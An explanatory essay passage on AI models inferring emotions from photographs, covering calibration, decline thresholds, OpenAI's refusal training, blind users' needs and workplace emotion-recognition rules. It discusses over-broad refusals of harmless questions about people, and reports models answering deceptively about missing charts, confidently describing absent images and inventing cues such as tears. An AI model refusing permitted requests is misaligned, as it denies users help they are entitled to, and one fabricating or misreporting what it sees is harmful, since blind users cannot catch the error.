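A model that is 95% confident in sadness scores almost perfectly against the observers' most common answer, but slightly worse than one that rules sadness out when both are scored against all the observers' answers. A calibration test that uses majority labels would therefore reward the overconfidence it was supposed to detect, at least on ambiguous pictures.

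Some results on emotion come close to a proper test. Training with DSPO's distribution reward brought the spread of a model's sampled answers closer to the spread of annotators' votes. For ratings of faces, the probability a model gave to "yes" agreed with experts better than its written answers did. Neither result measures the confidence a model states, because a model can answer "sad" in half of its samples and "fearful" in the rest while wording each answer as fact.

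A calibrated model would still need a rule for when to answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining is worth 0. Naming an emotion with probability *p* of being right is then worthwhile if

p > c / (1 + c)

If errors carry no penalty, the model should always guess, and rewarding correct labels trains it to do so. If the penalty for an error equals the gain from a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If the penalty is three times the gain, it needs more than 75%. With seven of 15 observers choosing "sad", that label has a probability of 47% and is worth giving only if *c*, the ratio of penalty to gain, is below about 0.88. Someone sorting holiday pictures might accept a guess that uncertain, but a manager deciding whether an employee is fit for promotion should not. The rule undervalues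 a list of readings by treating it as no answer, even though "sad or tired" would cover 12 of the 15 observers.

Results on factual questions suggest that training can make models decline more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two small models on short, text-only questions without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined about 1%. Its successor answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about 52%. The 49-point drop in wrong answers easily justifies the two-point drop in correct ones.

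OpenAI also rewarded the larger GPT-5 model for admitting that it could not complete a task, including tasks with a missing image. When asked about charts that had been removed, the model answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. On a broader test of questions that have no proper answer, it declined when it should have 53% of the time, up from 44%. The station photograph seems closer to this broader test, because the image is present and the model has to notice that the picture doesn't contain the answer. The result on missing charts may not generalize well either, since leading models still confidently described absent pictures in the later *Mirage* experiments.

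### What OpenAI taught its models to refuse

Developers have mostly focused on what users ask about an image. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) defines ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", in the image or the text. Its examples are answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. Testers found that early versions produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, one version talked about her weight.

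OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse. The training examples came from the testers' prompts, which people reviewed. For "What is this person's personality type?", the desired answer was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After training, the model refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inference in OpenAI's internal test. A second score, which counted only short refusals as correct, rose from 7.5% to 50%. By that standard, a long explanation of what the photograph doesn't show could count as the wrong style.

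A model that refused every question about people would also score 100%, and OpenAI published no comparable rate for harmless questions, though it called the refusals "fairly broad but imperfect". *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for photos of "the person with grey hair and glasses", to which the model replied that it can't assist with requests involving real people. This is one anecdote, but the request relied only on visible features.

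OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes a finer distinction, though for voices rather than images. It separates traits that a recording could not reveal, such as intelligence or religion, from those it plausibly could, such as an accent. The model was meant to refuse questions about the first kind and hedge on the second, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." It handled 84% of such requests correctly, up from 60% for an early version. The hedged answer includes its evidence and describes how the person sounds. An equivalent for the photograph would be "Judging by her posture, she looks sad", which is better than asserting grief but still offers only one reading.

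OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) still treated refusal as the goal for images. The table shows how often three models correctly refused requests for ungrounded inference.

| Requests | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Designed to get past the refusal | 92% | 81% | 82% |

These scores measure little about how models handle emotion. In 2023, OpenAI listed whether models should infer emotions from images of people as an open question, and the examples it has published since concern jobs, danger and personality. The tests also start from the user's question, but invented cues appear in the model's answer. For example, a model asked an acceptable question such as "What is happening in this picture?" can describe tears that aren't there.

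With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from all-or-nothing refusals to *safe completions*, which aim to be as helpful as possible within its safety policy. It developed the approach mainly for requests that could be used for harm, such as questions about biology. The same principle would favour describing the woman on the bench, or listing possible readings, over replying "I can't help with that." The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes only tests of disallowed requests that combine text and images. It gives no separate score for ungrounded inference, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the model interprets people more freely or more carefully than o3 did.

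### What blind and low-vision users ask for

The best argument for interpreting images comes from blind and low-vision people, who can't look at the pictures themselves. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 of them tested Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4V to describe photographs from their phones. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly told the tool's maker, Be My Eyes, that they wanted to know what they themselves looked like, as well as people they met and people in social media posts. OpenAI points out that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public space or looking in a mirror. It accepted the argument in part and began designing safeguards that would let the tool describe faces without naming anyone.

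The same testers complained about errors, which the model sometimes stated with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". It told one tester about an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes reported that errors became rarer and less severe during the test, but it still warned users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. Users could also leave the AI session and talk to a human volunteer.

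This is decent evidence that people want faces described and dislike false confidence. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because the published account doesn't separate wanting to hear that a friend is smiling from wanting to hear that she is happy. The account also comes from the two companies behind the product and doesn't say how many testers held each view. Chen and colleagues cite later research on visual assistance in which people who rely on generated descriptions were concerned about understanding of context. But Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study that found blind users differ in the balance they want between fullness and correctness.

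For these users, a bare description is less neutral than it seems, because they have to infer the mood of the platform from a bench, a bag and the time of day, while a sighted person sees it at a glance. A list of possible readings gives them those inferences without choosing one. "Her face isn't visible" may be the most useful part, since the listener can't see what the camera missed and might want to take another picture or ask a volunteer. The volunteer could confirm in seconds that there are no tears, but could only offer another opinion on whether the woman is sad or tired.

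An invented visual cue is especially harmful when the user is blind. A blind user who is told about tears that aren't in a photograph can't look at it to catch the error, as a sighted user could, and may offer condolences by mistake.

### Emotion at work and at school

The case for restraint is strongest when the person asking has power over the person in the picture. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that these systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is close to the cautious side of the dispute over reading faces. The second is that employers have power over workers, and schools over students, so a wrong inference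 could lead to unfair treatment.

Better models would weaken the first reason but not the second. An accurate system that told a manager which employees were unhappy would still be intrusive, and might be more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. According to the preamble, this doesn't cover physical states such as fatigue, or the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. For the woman on the bench, the definition would oddly cover "she looks sad" but not "her head is lowered" or "she looks tired", although the evidence for sadness and tiredness is the same lowered head.

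Companies have adopted similar rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services to infer an individual's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, with the same exception for medical or safety reasons. Microsoft's AI code of conduct is broader and bans attempts to infer emotional states from facial expressions, facial movements or speech patterns in any setting. The code excludes the position of the mouth, "smile or frown", from its list of sensitive attributes, which roughly follows the distinction between a cue and an interpretation. Microsoft was stricter in 2022, when it withdrew both smile detection and emotion inference from general use in its face analysis service, though it recognised that these features could be valuable in controlled accessibility settings.

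These rules depend on who is asking and where, so they can't replace grounding. A model could follow all of OpenAI's rules and still tell someone at home that the woman on the platform has been crying. The rules can also block a well-grounded answer. A blind employee might want to know how her colleagues are reacting to her presentation, but she is at work, and her reason is neither medical nor obviously about safety. Lawyers would have to decide whether the ban covers a tool she uses for herself, but it seems much less likely to cover a description of visible behaviour. "Two people are smiling, and one is looking at his phone" gives her most of what a sighted speaker would see, and she can judge for herself whether the talk is going well.
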